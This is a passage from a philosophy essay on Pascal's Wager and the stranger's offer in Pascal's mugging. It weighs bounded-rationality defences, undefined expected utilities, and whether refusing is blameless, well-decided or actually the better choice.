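The cases also differ in what the agent knows. Nobody can say whether getting up early helps or harms people in the distant future, whereas the stranger has said which act brings the reward. The passer-by has only one extra possibility to consider, and doing so takes a single multiplication. Thorstad and Mogensen recommend more careful modelling as the stakes rise, and the stakes here are high, at 10¹⁵ units. The only factor on their list that clearly favours ignoring the stranger is that nobody can test a forecast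 about his powers against past cases. Their argument would apply better if the passer-by had some evidence for beings who reward refusal and couldn't weigh it against the evidence for the stranger's claim.

Pascal's reader is closer to that position, because rival religions recommend different acts and the evidence about them is hard to compare. But his decision, unlike the choice of when to get up, may affect the rest of his life and possibly an eternity after it, and he can take years to make it. By Thorstad and Mogensen's reasoning, it deserves a good deal of thought.

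### When the ideal standard gives no answer

The objection that a standard for limited agents changes the subject assumes that the original question has an answer, which it may not in Pascal's case. Going out for a hamburger can have infinite expected utility, just as wagering outright can, because it might lead to wagering. If hell is infinitely bad, the expected utilities are undefined. An ideal agent who maximises expected utility can't rank these acts, so a limited agent who falls back on another sensible way of deciding has no ideal answer to approximate or avoid.

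The same defence may work against the stranger. Under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, every untried act has an undefined expected utility for an agent with unbounded utility, and the figure of 995 units covers only one of infinitely many possibilities. A passer-by who accepts those assumptions can reply that the ideal standard never supported the calculation in favour of paying.

The undefined sum seriously weakens the Wager, because we can no longer claim that expected utility requires us to accept it. But it doesn't support refusing, since the same standard recommends neither paying nor walking away. Human limits don't cause the problem either, because a mind with infinite memory would face the same undefined sum.

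An ideal agent can sometimes have an answer even when an expected utility is undefined or infinite. Adding 1 unit to every prize in a St. Petersburg game leaves its expected utility infinite, but any rational agent should prefer the improved game because it pays more however the coin falls. Schlesinger's principle of choosing the better chance of heaven would similarly rank Pascal's options, for those who accept it. A ceiling on utility would make every expected utility finite, so the ideal agent would have a definite answer about the stranger, which could be to refuse.

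### Three verdicts on walking on

"It is reasonable to walk on" can mean that the passer-by deserves no blame, that he decided in a good way, or that refusing was the better choice. Each can be true without the others, but people often move from one to another without noticing.

Thorstad and Mogensen describe an investor called Frank, who buys shares in a company because mysterious voices tell him to. The shares happen to be the best investment on the evidence available to him. Frank made the better choice in a terrible way, whereas the traveller who booked the dull hotel made a worse choice in a sensible way.

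A person can also deliberate well and still be open to blame. Thorstad imagines a mother who works long hours and has to give most of her attention to food, schooling and the electricity bill. She takes out a loan without thinking enough about how to repay it, and her family loses its home. He thinks that she divided her attention rationally but that her family can still blame her for the loan. This seems harsh, since her family might be angry about the eviction but admit that she couldn't have thought about everything. If Thorstad is right, though, even proof that the passer-by deliberated well wouldn't show that he is blameless.

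The arguments for refusing therefore need sorting by what they would establish if they succeeded:

| Argument for refusing | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| He had no time to think about the offer | He deserves no blame |
| Nobody can consider every hypothesis | He deserves no blame for missing one |
| One habit has to cover a thousand similar requests | He decided in a good way |
| A detailed forecast would add more error than it removed | He decided in a good way |
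| His last 5 units have a use worth more than 1,000 | Refusing is the better choice |
| Fraud has made the promise more than 200 times less credible | Refusing is the better choice |
| Utility has a low enough ceiling | Refusing is the better choice |
| Even an ideal agent should ignore a chance of 10⁻¹² | Refusing is the better choice |

If the passer-by is short of money, refusing can be the better choice, because he gives up something real when he pays. Limits on his time or memory support only the claims about blame and method, at least once he understands the offer and can accept it as easily as refuse it. The argument for a threshold could establish more only if it held for agents without human limits.

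If Tarsney's permissivism is right and ideal rationality allows both paying and refusing, the passer-by doesn't have to show that refusing is better. He can say that both are permissible and that he prefers to keep his 5 units. That would fully answer someone who claimed he was rationally required to pay, but it would not entitle him to say that paying is irrational.

Pascal's agnostic can't use all of these defences. He has known about the offer since childhood, so he can't claim he had no time. A habit that protects him from swindlers in the street is a poor guide to a decision he may make only once. If heaven is infinitely good, declining isn't the better choice even if he has a better use for his money or the offer becomes 200 times less credible. To justify declining, he would need a ceiling on utility, a reason to treat the probability as zero, or a rival wager that he has better reason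 to accept.
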